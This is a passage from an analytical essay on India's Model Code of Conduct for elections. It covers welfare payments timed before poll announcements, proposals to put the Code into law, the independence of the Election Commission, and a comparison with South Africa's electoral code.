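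Three weeks is almost certainly the right figure, because both Parliament and one of the two parties to the settlement give it. It is not a strict limit, since the agreed wording was that the gap would not "ordinarily" be longer. The committee's report says in one place that the gap cannot exceed three weeks and in another that it "invariably" does. The High Court described the gap in Punjab as more than three weeks, but the dates in its judgment put it at 14 days.

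The settlement restrains the Commission as well as the government, since without it the Commission could make the Code apply for longer by announcing elections earlier. No similar limit applies to when the Code ends. In 2024, when India voted in seven phases, the Code ran from 16 March to 4 June, or 80 days.

The settlement also rested on the assumption that the Commission would decide when the contest began, but in 2004 the government decided. On 27 January the cabinet chose to call an early national election, and the Lok Sabha was dissolved on 6 February, eight months before its term ended. The Commission needed time to draw up a schedule and announced the dates on 29 February. During those 33 days the government kept running "India Shining", an advertising campaign about the country's progress that cost taxpayers at least tens of millions of rupees. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee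 correctly pointed out that the Code was not yet in force. The new chief election commissioner, T.S. Krishnamurthy, could only offer a personal view that nobody should use public money for electoral advantage.

Frontline reported that on the day of the announcement the deputy prime minister, L.K. Advani, was campaigning in Karnataka by road because he could no longer use his official aircraft under the Code. The government had ignored the spirit of the Code for a month, but it followed the explicit rules within hours of the announcement.

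### Payments before the announcement

When a code has a precise start date, a government knows how long it has left to act. DAKSH, an Indian research group, writes that before the 2024 election new flyovers and railway stations seemed to open everywhere, and then the openings suddenly stopped. It cites a newspaper report that government departments were rushing through project approvals because they expected the Code to start. This is displacement, which means moving restricted conduct to just outside the covered period. It is also what a government would do if it took the Code seriously, since one that planned to ignore the rules would have no reason to hurry.

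Direct payments to voters are easier to trace. Indian sources report the amounts in lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million). In 2025, Bihar's state government created a scheme that gave one woman in each family 10,000 rupees to help her start a small business. Deccan Herald's *Bihar Assembly Elections 2025* (2025) and The Federal (2025) together give most of the dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
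| 29 August | The state cabinet approves the scheme |
| 26 September | Prime Minister Modi launches it, and 75 lakh (7.5 million) women receive the money |
| 3 October | Another 25 lakh (2.5 million) women receive it |
| 6 October | Another 21 lakh (2.1 million) receive it, and the Commission announces the election |
| 17, 24 and 31 October | Further payments, according to an opposition complaint |
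| 6 and 11 November | Bihar votes |

On 31 October the home minister, Amit Shah, told a rally that 1.41 crore (14.1 million) women had received the money. If so, about 86 percent of them had it by the day of the announcement, and the other 2 million or so received it while the Code was in force. A petition described in SabrangIndia's *PIL filed in the Patna High Court* puts the second group at 2.5 million.

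Manoj Jha, an opposition member of Parliament, complained to the Commission about the October payments and another due on 7 November, between the two days of voting. The Commission does not seem to have published a ruling. The Sunday Guardian's *RJD lodges complaint with EC against Bihar government's pre-poll fund disbursals* quotes unnamed officials as saying the payments were lawful because the government had approved the scheme before the Code began.

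That defence works for women who were already on the list on 6 October, since the Code allows payments to people whom a welfare scheme has identified by name, but it works less well for anyone who joined afterwards. In the Supreme Court, a lawyer for the Jan Suraaj Party claimed that more than 35 lakh (3.5 million) people had enrolled just after the announcement. The judges did not examine the claim. They replied that this scheme concerned women's self-help groups and that "direct transfer schemes are different", according to Outlook India's *SC Refuses To Hear Jan Suraaj's Plea Seeking Annulment Of Bihar Polls*.

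Jan Suraaj had won none of the 243 seats, while the ruling alliance had taken 202. The party asked the Court to annul the whole election. At the hearing on 6 February 2026, the bench said that "somebody should have challenged the scheme itself then", according to Business Today's *Once people reject you* (2026). The Wire's *Supreme Court Dismisses Jan Suraaj Plea on Bihar Polls* reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant said the Court was looking seriously at election giveaways, but wouldn't do so for a party that had "lost everything". Jan Suraaj withdrew the petition, with permission to try the High Court.

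Two weeks later, in *Anil Kumar Versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), the Patna High Court dismissed a different petitioner's request for an inquiry because he had not first complained to the Commission and had given no specific instances of payments under the Code. The judges told him to seek the payment dates through a freedom-of-information request.

So neither court decided whether the payments broke the Code. The Supreme Court's advice to sue earlier made sense for the remedy Jan Suraaj wanted, but suing earlier would not have helped anyone rely on the Code. A challenger could have gone to court during the 38 days between the cabinet's approval and the election announcement, but the Code did not yet apply.

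Assam's government made payments even closer to the start of the code. On 10 March 2026 it sent 9,000 rupees to each of 40 lakh (4 million) women, a total of 3,600 crore (36 billion) rupees. The state called it the largest single-day transfer in its history (Assam Tribune, *Assam govt transfers Rs 3600 crore to 40 lakh families under Orunodoi*). *Assam Transfers Rs 3,800 Crore To 40 Lakh Women* (Dhital, 2026) noted that the Commission was expected to announce the election within days. On 13 March, Modi was due to begin a visit to open or lay foundation stones for projects worth more than 47,600 crore rupees (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

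Assam's payment was easier to defend than Bihar's because its scheme, Orunodoi, was not new. PRS Legislative Research's *Assam Budget Analysis 2026-27* dates the scheme to October 2020, when it paid 830 rupees a month. The monthly sum had reached 1,250 rupees by 2022. But 9,000 rupees is more than seven monthly payments at that rate, and the state paid out almost as much in one day as in all of financial year 2024–25 (3,680 crore). Opposition parties called the payment an "enticement", as Deccan Herald's *Assam government to transfer Rs 9000 each to 40 lakh women* reports. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have ruled on it, and it is hard to see what the Commission could have cited against it.

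### A cooling-off period

Saurabh Raj, an election researcher writing in Outlook India, proposes a cooling-off period of three to six months before elections. During that time a government could not make large, non-routine payments unless they belonged to an established scheme with a regular schedule. Raj also wants fixed payment dates for all welfare schemes and a public dashboard of major transfers.

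The national government and the Law Commission, which advises it on legal reform, have both supported versions of this idea. According to the judgment in the Punjab case, in October 1969 the government favoured a convention against spending from ministers' discretionary grants in the three months before polling. PRS Legislative Research describes a Law Commission proposal to restrict government advertising for up to six months before a legislature's term expires. The proposal exempted advertisements about poverty and health programmes, which is a very large exception because poverty programmes are what governments most like to advertise.

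A cooling-off period could make early payments less useful, though governments could still make them. Suppose a payment in the last week wins 100,000 votes, and its effect fades by a tenth each month. Under the present rules, a government can pay the day before the announcement, about a month before voting in Bihar's case, and still win 90,000. A three-month rule would reduce that to about 73,000 at most, and a six-month rule to about 53,000. Nobody knows how fast voters' gratitude fades. If it hardly fades, even six months would achieve little.

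Three months would have been long enough to include Bihar's scheme, which the cabinet approved ten weeks before voting began. Assam is a harder case because, although a monthly payment of 1,250 rupees would plainly qualify as routine, the government could describe a single payment of 9,000 rupees as part of the same established scheme. The rule would therefore have to cover the amount and date of each payment as well as the age of the scheme.

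Maharashtra has tried something close to this. Its state election commission, a separate body that runs local elections, learned from news reports that the government might pay two monthly instalments of a women's benefit together just before a local vote. It wrote to the chief secretary on a Sunday and asked for an answer the next day. According to The Hitavada's *Advance payment under 'Ladki Bahin' scheme barred during poll code*, the commission then allowed regular and pending instalments but barred advance ones. Officials can therefore apply the distinction quickly, but a government could get round it by holding back instalments for several months, calling them pending, and paying them all before the vote. Capping each payment at the usual monthly amount would prevent this, though women would wait longer for their arrears when a delay was genuine.

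A cooling-off period also restricts ordinary government. State and national elections often fall in different years, so a six-month rule could apply for 12 months in every 60, or a fifth of the time, not counting local elections. A new government might have a good reason to start a large relief scheme in one of those months. A three-month rule limited to cash and gifts seems more reasonable.

The period would need to be counted back from a known date. The announcement date can't be used because nobody knows it three months ahead. The date the legislature's term expires would work for most elections, but it would not have covered the early election of 2004. To cover that election, the rule would have to start on the day the government decided to hold it.

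The Commission would also have trouble claiming the authority to impose a three-month rule by letter, because the settlement after the Punjab case tied the Code to the election announcement. It could cite the manifesto guidelines, which the Supreme Court allowed to apply before the announcement. But a ban on spending public money interferes with government much more than a request to explain a promise does. A cooling-off period would probably need either the governing parties' agreement or an act of Parliament.

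### The case for a statute

Parliament came close to considering such an act in 1990. An official committee on electoral reform under Dinesh Goswami proposed making violations of 11 of the Code's rules electoral offences. These rules were nearly identical to Part VII, which covers the party in power. The government put all 11 into a bill that May, but the bill went to a committee, and a later government withdrew it in June 1994.

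The Parliamentary Standing Committee on Personnel, Public Grievances, Law and Justice revived the idea in 2013, when it recommended moving the Code into the Representation of the People Act, 1951 or the rules under it. One of its reasons was constitutional. Parliament had given the Commission the power to register parties but not to remove them, and in 1994 the Commission gave itself the power to withdraw recognition through paragraph 16A. The Commission's representative pointed out that losing recognition is different from losing registration, but the committee thought that a party without its symbol was almost dysfunctional either way. In Rediff's *Parliament panel for taking away some powers from EC* (2013), the committee's chairman, Shantaram Naik, objected that "Nobody authorised the EC to create a law".

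This argument is serious even for people who admire the Commission, because the Commission writes the rules, decides who has broken them and chooses the penalty. A penalty that could cripple a national party ought to come from an elected legislature, and the threat of it might be more believable if it did. Doubts about who authorised paragraph 16A may be another reason the Commission has been so reluctant to use it.

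A statute could also tell people in advance what they may do. Members of the committee complained that the Commission issued so many orders during campaigns that candidates struggled to comply. Officials have sometimes stretched the Code to cover things that had little to do with an election. Frontline (2009) reports that the Commission that year told a students' organisation in Vadodara to close an exhibition about Bhagat Singh, a revolutionary hanged in 1931. It also sent a notice to Bihar's police chief for visiting the chief minister on the festival of Holi. The police chief said he had gone to brief the minister about a place where three people had been killed.

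The same uncertainty affects cash payments, where much more is at stake. In Maharashtra, an election body published a rule about which instalments the government could pay. In Bihar, the only explanation the public got came from unnamed officials, who said that a five-week-old scheme was not new. A statute could define what counts as a new scheme, specify whether the government may enrol more people after the announcement, and apply that definition to every state.

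Equal treatment would also be easier to check. A court has to hear both sides and give reasons, the loser can appeal, and a complainant can compare the judgment with earlier ones. But the Commission can leave a complaint unanswered, which matters a lot to opposition parties that suspect it of overlooking the ruling party's breaches. Under a statute, those parties could take the minister to court themselves.

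A late penalty can still deter. In 1975 a High Court unseated Indira Gandhi over an election held four years earlier, and no later prime minister can have thought that irrelevant. In the compliance condition, a large enough penalty can make up for delay. Suppose, with the earlier invented figures, that a court takes so long that only a fifth of the loss counts, but it imposes a penalty of 500 in a fifth of cases. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.2 × 500 + 2), or about 16, against a gain of 10, so the party complies. If the court convicts in only a tenth of cases, the expected loss falls to about 8 and the party does not comply.

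### The case against

The Commission has given the same answer for more than a decade. As PRS Legislative Research summarises it, an election has to be finished in about 45 days, and court proceedings usually take longer. In 2013 the Commission's representative told the committee that a statute would complicate enforcement during a campaign, because legal battles over each violation would drag on until a remedy was pointless. He preferred to think of the Commission as an umpire who shows a yellow card and restarts the game.

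Indian court cases give ample reason to worry about delay. A flying squad raided a candidate's home and business during a 2014 by-election in Bellary, and in September 2017 the Supreme Court of India was still asking the Commission and the national government to respond. *Black Money In Elections Corrupts Democracy* (Anjum, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Supreme Court gave investigators one year to finish cases about election cash, with extensions only for recorded reasons. That is about eight times as long as a 45-day election, and it covers only the investigation. The fast-track courts that the parliamentary committee proposed for election disputes would have had 12 months to decide.

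Jagdeep Chhokar, a founder of the campaign group Association for Democratic Reforms, thought the delay was intentional. In *Model code and misconduct*, Chhokar (2012) called the legal status of the Code a pretext for curbing the Commission's power, since politicians knew the courts would be slow. He offers no direct evidence of anyone's motives, but the 2013 committee gave some grounds for suspicion by wanting the Code to start at notification instead of announcement. It argued that long, multi-phase elections had paralysed development work, for as long as five or six months in some states. That is a real problem, but the later start would save at most a few weeks, and those are the weeks when a government knows the polling date and has most to gain from a new scheme. Holding elections in fewer phases would save more time without giving ministers that opportunity.

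The Law Commission made another argument in an opinion for a parliamentary committee on simultaneous national and state elections. According to ThePrint's *Legal codification of model code will hamper its enforcement* (2025), it said that violations need a response within days or even hours, and that a statute might end up "whittling down" the Election Commission's powers. The legal reasoning follows from the *Gill* judgment, which lets the Election Commission fill gaps in the law but not depart from it. If Parliament lists 11 offences and sends them to the courts, a minister accused of one of them could argue that only a judge may now respond, and a minister accused of other misconduct could argue that Parliament had considered the matter and left it out.

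The Law Commission also fears that putting the code into law would make it rigid. The Election Commission can change its instructions by letter, as it did for re-employed retired officials, whereas amending a statute to deal with deepfakes could take years. But the committee's members were complaining about this same freedom when they described a flood of orders during campaigns. It can look like flexibility or arbitrary power, depending on how well the Election Commission uses it.

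Courts have given the Code a fair amount of legal support without any statute. LiveLaw's *Election Commission's Ban On Political Advertisements In Delhi Metro During Model Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Delhi High Court rejected an advertising company's challenge to the Commission's ban on political advertisements in metro trains and stations while the Code is in force. Because Parliament has not put the Code into law, the Commission has more freedom to act than a badly drafted law would give it.

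### Whether a statute has to be slow

The 45-day argument is a strong objection to requiring a court ruling before anyone can act, but a much weaker one to a statute that leaves the Commission free to act in the meantime and adds a court penalty afterwards. India already does this for the rules in Part I. The law against appealing to religion for votes may be slow, but the Commission was still able to ban Yogi Adityanath from campaigning in 2019.

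Some members of the 2013 committee saw this. The minutes of its 22 May meeting record the view that, because time is short during elections, the Code should be enforceable independently and legal recourse "may follow separately". The committee's final recommendation omitted this view and came close to the opposite one, referring to leaving "no vacuum" for the Commission's residual powers to fill.

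The Commission is also slower than its case implies. The law ministry's Department of Legal Affairs told the committee that the Commission normally dealt with violations within a couple of days, which may be true for posters. But it took much longer to deal with Mayawati's speech in 2019, until the Supreme Court intervened, and no ruling on the Bihar payments appeared before the votes were cast. S.Y. Quraishi, a former chief election commissioner, told Business Standard that the courts must become faster, which would be worth doing whether or not the Code becomes law.

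The best candidate for legislation is a short list of documented acts: new grants, lump-sum payments, foundation stones and government advertisements. Officials can date these acts to the day, so a judge could later decide whether they fell within the covered period without interpreting a speech. The statute would need to expressly preserve the Commission's power to stop such acts at once, and it could set the three-month cooling-off period that the Commission probably can't impose alone. Rally speeches are better left to the Commission, because a ruling on them is of little use after polling day and Parliament would struggle to define the offence.

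Parliament would have to pass such a law, and the party that controls it benefits from the present gaps. The 1990 bill never became law. The 2013 proposal would have put the Code into statute but shortened the period it covers. If that is the only statute available, the Code probably does more good as it is.

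## Independence: who appoints the enforcer and how it treats the ruling party

As long as the Code is not law, three commissioners decide what it means, who has broken it and what to do about it. The government, which Part VII of the Code restrains, has a large say in choosing them.

### What protects a commissioner

The Constitution protects the chief election commissioner well. Parliament can remove the chief only by the process it uses for a Supreme Court judge, which requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each house. Nobody can worsen the chief's conditions of service after the appointment. The term is six years, or until the chief turns 65.

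The other two commissioners have much less protection because the chief can recommend their removal (Hindustan Times, *Parliament for CEC, the CEC for ECs*, 2026). But the government can refuse. Chief Election Commissioner N. Gopalaswami asked the government to remove a colleague, Navin Chawla, who had close links with the Congress party's leading family (Anand, *EC divide raises questions over autonomy*, 2026). The government refused, and Chawla later became chief. A commissioner is therefore fairly safe unless they lose the support of both the chief and the government.

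These rules do not protect the posts themselves. Article 324 lets the president, who acts on the government's advice, decide how many commissioners there are. One government added two in October 1989, weeks before a general election, and the next abolished both posts on 1 January 1990. The two commissioners lost their jobs after eleven weeks, without any need for the removal procedure.

The Commission also depends on borrowed staff. It has about 300 employees of its own, whereas the 2026 election in West Bengal alone needed about 450,000 polling officers. The Constitution requires the president and state governors to supply staff when the Commission asks, but most of them go back to working for a government afterwards.

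### From one commissioner to three

On 1 October 1993, two months after T.N. Seshan postponed elections across the country, the government appointed two more commissioners, M.S. Gill and G.V.G. Krishnamurthy, to the Commission he had run alone. An ordinance issued the same day gave all three equal pay and required them to decide by majority when they could not agree, so the two new commissioners could outvote Seshan.

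Seshan went to court, and *T.N.Seshan, Chief Election Commissioner of India Versus Union of India & Ors* (Chief Justice Ahmadi, 1995) summarises his argument that the ruling Congress party was retaliating because he had enforced the Code strictly. He said that his action against officials had contributed to the party's defeat in the state of Tripura, and that he had refused requests from the party, including the prime minister, to postpone four state elections. The government denied any connection and said that advisory bodies had long recommended a commission with several members.

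Both accounts could be true, since a government can adopt a sensible reform out of anger at someone. The timing supports Seshan's version. But the enlargement had little immediate effect, because in November 1993 the Supreme Court left him in complete control while it considered the case. The court upheld the enlargement in July 1995, and the majority rule has applied ever since.

Majority rule makes the Commission less dependent on one person's character, which can make it either bolder or more timid. If each of the three commissioners independently has a 30 percent chance of favouring a penalty, a majority will favour it only 22 percent of the time. The figure rises to 78 percent if each has a 70 percent chance. One commissioner, whether a strict enforcer like Seshan or a chief who wants to protect a party, can no longer overrule the other two. The Commission's willingness to penalise a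 party therefore depends heavily on who appoints its members.

### The appointments law

For most of the Commission's history, the president appointed commissioners on the prime minister's advice. The Constitution allowed Parliament to legislate on appointments, but Parliament had not done so by March 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *Anoop Baranwal v. Union of India*. The Court ordered that a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should recommend appointments until Parliament passed a law. Parliament passed one that December, before any seat fell vacant, so the committee never recommended anyone.

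The 2023 Act replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister nominated by the prime minister, so the government now has two of the committee's three votes. In *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India*, Justice Datta (2026) sets out other provisions that help the government further. The law minister and two senior officials draw up a list of five candidates, but the committee may choose someone who is not on it. A vacancy on the committee does not invalidate an appointment, so one made without an opposition member could still stand.

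All three current commissioners were appointed through this process. Before the first appointments in March 2024, the opposition's representative complained that he had received more than 200 names the night before the meeting and the shortlist only minutes before it. In February 2025, the committee chose Gyanesh Kumar as chief election commissioner, the first appointed under the Act, despite objections from the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi.

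The government argues that independence does not depend on having a judge on the committee, and that the opposition leader now has a vote, which he did not have before. Seshan's career supports the first point, since a government appointed him without any such committee. But that government fell within months, and the government he later fought had not chosen him. A party that stays in power for a decade chooses every commissioner, and by 2019 the BJP-led government had appointed all three.

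Campaigners challenged the Act in January 2024. At the hearings in 2026, the government's lawyers first defended the Act on its merits and then asked for a larger bench. On 23 September the two judges disagreed over that request. Justice Datta opposed it, and The New Indian Express' *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (2026) reports his warning that the Act risked "executive control" of the Commission. Justice S.C. Sharma thought five judges should hear the case. The two agreed to send it straight to the chief justice for a five-judge bench, which was due to begin hearing it on 8 December, according to Webindia123's *SC constitutes 5-judge bench to hear challenge to 2023 law* (2026). Commissioners appointed under the disputed Act have meanwhile overseen a national election and several state elections.

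### The complaints against Modi in 2019

The best-known dispute over the Commission's impartiality happened four years before the new law, so the law cannot explain it. In April 2019 Congress complained about several of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speeches, including one in which he asked young voters to dedicate their votes to the people behind the air strike in Pakistan. In early May the Supreme Court gave the Commission a few days to decide the outstanding complaints against Modi and Amit Shah, then the BJP's president.

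The Commission dismissed the complaints. It said it had examined the speeches, using a certified transcript in the air-strike case, and found no violation. One commissioner, Ashok Lavasa, disagreed and wrote dissent notes on decisions to clear top BJP leaders, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SIR Row Brings Past Election Commission Differences Into Focus* (2026). Lavasa wanted the published orders to mention his dissents and stopped attending meetings on the Code when they did not. The Commission voted two to one to keep dissents in its internal files. The chief commissioner, Sunil Arora, said members were not expected to be clones of one another and that such disagreements were normal.

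The Supreme Court closed the case once the Commission had ruled, without considering whether the Commission was right. It told the Congress politician who had brought the case to challenge the orders separately.

Lavasa's dissent is better evidence of undue leniency than the dismissals alone, because he had seen the files and the same government had appointed him. But two other commissioners had also seen the files, and the speeches were open to more than one reading. The decision to keep the dissents private is harder to defend, because outsiders could not compare the two sides' reasons. Lavasa was in line to become chief in 2021 but left the Commission in 2020 for a post at the Asian Development Bank.

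The campaign bans of April 2019 are evidence against simple party bias. Two of the four banned politicians belonged to the BJP, one of them a national minister. The Commission seems to have been willing to punish well-known BJP politicians, but not the two who led the party.

### The Banswara notices

Speaking about Muslims at a rally in Banswara, Rajasthan, on 21 April 2024, Modi said that Congress would take people's wealth and give it to "infiltrators" and those with more children. Four days later the Commission sent a notice to the BJP's president, J.P. Nadda. It sent a nearly identical one to Congress's president, Mallikarjun Kharge, about BJP complaints over speeches by Kharge and Rahul Gandhi.

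The Commission explained that parties are primarily responsible for their star campaigners, whose speeches have more serious consequences than others'. Rajiv Kumar, then the chief commissioner, later said that it had deliberately left the top two leaders on each side alone and treated the party presidents equally.

Treating two parties equally is fair only if they have done similar things. If one leader has attacked a religious minority and another has exaggerated a rival's plans, sending both the same notice makes the offences look alike and punishes the second party more heavily relative to what it did. The Commission could have avoided this by judging each speech separately, even if that meant sending one party a notice and the other nothing.

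The Commission was also slow to act. On 13 May the Delhi High Court declined to order action over the Banswara speech because the Commission was already dealing with it. The Commission issued its directions on 22 May, a month after the speech, when five of the seven phases of voting were over. It rejected both parties' defences, told the BJP to stop its campaigners from making speeches that could divide society along religious lines, and told Congress not to suggest that its opponents might abolish the Constitution. It banned nobody from campaigning, although it had banned two BJP politicians in 2019 for appeals to religion.

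### West Bengal in 2026

The Commission acted much faster in West Bengal, where the Trinamool Congress, an opponent of the BJP, ran the state government. It announced the state's election on 15 March 2026 and immediately began replacing senior officials, including the chief secretary, the home secretary, the state police chief and the police commissioner of Kolkata. Deccan Chronicle reports that the Commission also barred the replaced officials from election work.

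In its letter, the Commission said only that it had reviewed preparations for the election, according to News On AIR's *Election Commission orders major administrative reshuffle in West Bengal* (2026). The chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, protested that nobody had accused the officials of misconduct or neglect of duty (ETV Bharat, 2026). The BJP accused its opponents of trying to malign a constitutional institution. By mid-April, critics were challenging the transfer of more than 1,000 administrative and police officers.

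On 31 March the Calcutta High Court dismissed two petitions from a Trinamool politician challenging the Commission's transfers of officials (News On AIR's *Calcutta High Court rejects Pleas challenging transfer of Bureaucrats by EC* (2026)). It also rejected a petition from a lawyer who represents the state government. That petition, according to Verdictum, objected that the Commission had moved the heads of development departments as well as police and election officials. The court found no demonstrable harm to the public, and it rejected the claim of bias because the Commission had transferred similar or higher numbers of officers in other states (Verdictum's *No Step-Motherly Treatment*).

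On 16 April the Supreme Court dismissed another challenge and remarked on the lack of trust between the state and the Commission. It left open whether the Commission must consult a state before transferring that state's officials (News On AIR, *Supreme Court dismisses plea against ECI’s officer transfers in West Bengal*, 2026). But the Commission lost a smaller case the next day. It had appointed college professors to run polling stations, which its own guidelines allowed only when unavoidable. The High Court cancelled the appointments because the Commission had produced nothing to show that they were unavoidable (Chatterjee, *ECI Cannot Bypass Its Own Rules*, 2026).

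The comparison with other states is the Commission's best defence. Its 2024 record also helps: it removed the home secretaries of six states, four of which had governments led by the BJP or its allies. But a count of transfers can't show whether the reasons were equally good in each state, and the Commission gave too little explanation in West Bengal for outsiders to check its reasons.

The transfers also show an imbalance that would exist even if the commissioners were completely fair. A state government can lose its chief secretary and police chief within hours of an election announcement, but the national government's most senior officials seem never to have faced anything similar, even in a national election. A party that governs only a state is therefore more exposed to the Commission's strongest everyday power than one that governs the country.

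The BJP won 208 of West Bengal's 294 seats and took over the state government for the first time. Nobody has shown that the transfers affected the result. Their effect is hard to isolate because the outgoing government had been in power for 15 years and was unpopular with many voters. The Commission had also removed about 9 million names from the voter rolls before the election, a separate and disputed step that makes the effect of the transfers even harder to isolate.

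### Disagreement inside the Commission

The revision of the voter rolls also divided the commissioners. In September 2026 The Indian Express reported that two of them, Sukhbir Singh Sandhu and Vivek Joshi, had recorded objections 14 times in ten months to decisions made without their knowledge. Most of the objections concerned the rolls, not the Code, but they show how the three-member Commission can work in practice. The 2023 Act keeps majority rule, so Sandhu and Joshi could have outvoted Kumar, but according to Anand the full Commission did not meet between May and August.

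The Commission replied that all three members had approved the revision and that the objections were routine (The New Indian Express' *EC says reported internal objections were routine, rejects questions over its functioning* (2026)). Three days after the report, the commissioners met and promised to circulate agendas in advance and keep minutes. Without these modest reforms, a majority may not find out about a decision in time to stop it.

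The affair is mixed evidence about the appointments law. A committee with a government majority chose both Sandhu and Joshi, the commissioners who objected, so such appointments do not guarantee a docile Commission. But the two had to oppose a chief who could recommend their removal, and they had no comparable power over him.

Opposition parties have tried to remove Kumar, whom they accuse of helping the BJP. The Hitavada's *Oppn to seek motion in Parlt for CEC’s removal* (2026) reports that their first notice, submitted in both houses, was rejected. A second, which 73 members submitted in April, was still pending in September, when the opposition was preparing a third. In October the Speaker of the Lok Sabha said only that he would examine any new notice under the rules (Outlook India's *Om Birla Says Any New Notice Seeking CEC’s Removal Will Follow Rules* (2026)). *250 MPs back “public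 impeachment” of CEC Gyanesh Kumar* (Rao, 2026) reports that the opposition passed a symbolic resolution to "impeach" Kumar at the end of that month, with the backing of 250 members of Parliament.

That is less than a third of Parliament's 788 seats, and removal needs two-thirds of those voting in each house. The threshold is meant to protect a chief who annoys the government, but it protects one who favours the government just as well, because the ruling alliance can block the vote.

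### When the odds differ between parties

The compliance condition used a single probability of escalation, q, but q differs between parties when the enforcer is biased. In the earlier invented example, a breach gains a party 10 and the penalty is 50. If the ruling party faces a 5 percent chance of escalation, its expected loss is 0.8 × (0.05 × 50 + 2), or 3.6, which is less than the gain, so it breaks the code. If its rival faces a 50 percent chance, the rival's expected loss is 0.8 × (0.5 × 50 + 2), or 21.6, so it complies.

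The table compares this with an enforcer that treats both parties alike. It assumes that a breach is worth the same to each.

| Enforcer | Expected cost to ruling party | Expected cost to rival | Who breaks the code | Ruling party's lead from breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but impartial (q = 0.05 for both) | 3.6 | 3.6 | Both | 0 |
| Firm and impartial (q = 0.3 for both) | 13.6 | 13.6 | Neither | 0 |
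| Partial (q = 0.05 and 0.5) | 3.6 | 21.6 | Ruling party only | 10 |

The ruling party still gains 6.4 under the partial enforcer, after subtracting its expected loss of 3.6. The rival would do better under a weak enforcer that let everyone off, because it could then answer each breach with one of its own. When the enforcer is partial, the rival's restraint becomes an advantage for the ruling party, which can also truthfully say that the Commission has punished its rival more often.

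The code can favour the incumbent even when both sides face equal odds of punishment, if they believe that the Commission favours the incumbent, because parties act on what they expect. Datta similarly said that the Commission must also be seen to act independently. An opposition party that expects punishment however it behaves has even less reason to comply, since obeying the rules no longer lowers its risk.

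A code with a biased enforcer can still be better for the opposition than no code, because it can restrict things that only the ruling party can do. Suppose a ruling party could gain 7 from grants and government advertising and 3 from inflammatory speeches, while its rival could gain only the 3 from speeches. Without a code, the ruling party leads by 7. If civil servants block the grants and advertising under the code, but the Commission punishes only the rival's speeches, the lead falls to 3. If civil servants allow the grants and advertising, the lead rises to 10.

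Opposition parties keep taking complaints to a Commission they call biased, perhaps because the Code still stops some uses of public money and official power available only to a government, even when the Commission is reluctant to discipline the prime minister.

Nobody can calculate the real odds for each party, because the Commission's published figures do not show who each complaint was against. The Commission could largely settle the matter by publishing each complaint with the name of the accused, the date of its decision and its reasons, including any dissent. Researchers could then compare how it treated similar speeches by politicians from different parties.

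## How election codes have fared in other countries

When T.N. Seshan ran India's Election Commission, he made bigger threats, publicised violations and defied the government at the same time, so we cannot tell from India's record alone which of the four conditions matters most. Other countries combine these conditions differently. South Africa can imprison people for breaking its code, while British ministers follow guidance that no court will enforce.

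The codes also cover different conduct. International IDEA's *Country experiences* gives examples from nine countries, most of them voluntary agreements among parties. Ghana's and Nigeria's codes deal mainly with violence and insults between rivals, as the early parts of India's Code do. The British and Australian rules restrain governments, as Part VII of India's Code does. South Africa's code does some of both.

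### South Africa's penalties

Parties and candidates in South Africa must sign the Electoral Code of Conduct before they may contest a national election. It binds them from the official notice calling the election until the result is declared. Under the *Electoral Act, 1998*, a court that finds a breach can issue a formal warning or a fine of up to 200,000 rand, about 11,000 dollars. It can also stop a party from advertising or holding rallies, subtract votes from its total, disqualify its candidates or cancel its registration. A criminal conviction can bring up to ten years in prison. These penalties are close to the full pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

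The leading case began on 20 March 2014, seven weeks before a national election, when the opposition Democratic Alliance (DA) texted nearly 1.6 million voters that an official report showed how President Jacob Zuma "stole your money to build his R246m home". The report had criticised Zuma for failing to question the spending on his house, but it had not accused him of theft. His party, the African National Congress (ANC), went to court over the message, lost, and then won on appeal. The Electoral Court ordered the DA to text a retraction to the same phones.

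In *Democratic Alliance v African National Congress and Another* (2015), the Constitutional Court of South Africa reversed that order by seven votes to three, eight months after the election. Five of the seven judges in the majority reasoned that because the penalties were so severe, any doubt about what the rule covered should favour the accused. They read the message as an opinion about the report, and the rule did not forbid opinions. They also thought a rival could answer such a claim faster at a rally or on the radio than in court. The three dissenters read the message as a false statement of fact.

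Severe penalties therefore have a drawback that isn't visible in India, where the Commission rarely imposes any. Judges read a rule more narrowly when breaking it could end a candidacy, so in the compliance condition, raising S (the violator's loss from a penalty) can lower q (the probability of getting one).

The same reasoning later helped a sitting president. On 26 May 2024, three days before a national election, President Cyril Ramaphosa gave a televised speech about the previous five years that covered crime, power cuts and unemployment. The DA accused him of using his office to campaign for the ANC. It asked for the maximum fine and a 1 percent cut in the ANC's votes, but later dropped the second request. In *Democratic Alliance v Ramaphosa and Others* (2024), the Electoral Court of South Africa accepted that the code limits how a president may use official power. But it thought an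 ordinary viewer would take Ramaphosa's "we" to mean the whole country, and it dismissed the case that October, almost five months after the speech.

The judges counted it in Ramaphosa's favour that he never mentioned the ANC. That seems generous, because everyone knows he leads the party. They also saw no evidence that the speech had influenced any voter, but this would be almost impossible to prove about any one speech. India's ban on advertising the government's achievements at public expense does not require proof that voters were influenced.

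The Electoral Commission of South Africa won a case in 2024, but too late to affect the vote. The Citizen's *MK party's Visvin Reddy, Bonginkosi Khanyile fined R150K over election 'threats'* (2024) reports that in March two members of uMkhonto weSizwe, Zuma's new party, threatened violence if the commission barred him from standing. The commission asked the Electoral Court to disqualify one of them, Visvin Reddy, who was a candidate. According to the court's judgment, *Electoral Commission v Reddy and Others* (2024), the judges heard the case the day before the vote and ruled five weeks after it. By then Reddy was a member of parliament. The court fined each man 150,000 rand but suspended the fines for five years.

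This supports the Indian Commission's warning that putting a code into law would slow its enforcement, although the court and the South African commission both contributed to the delay. The commission's lawyers finished their investigation on 26 March, but it did not file the case until 25 April. If it had filed at once, the judges might have ruled before polling day.

The commission pursued Reddy after a complaint from the ANC, the ruling party, but took no side in the case against Ramaphosa. The two cases are weak evidence of bias, because threatening violence is much worse than giving a self-congratulatory speech, but the contrast would still worry an opposition party.

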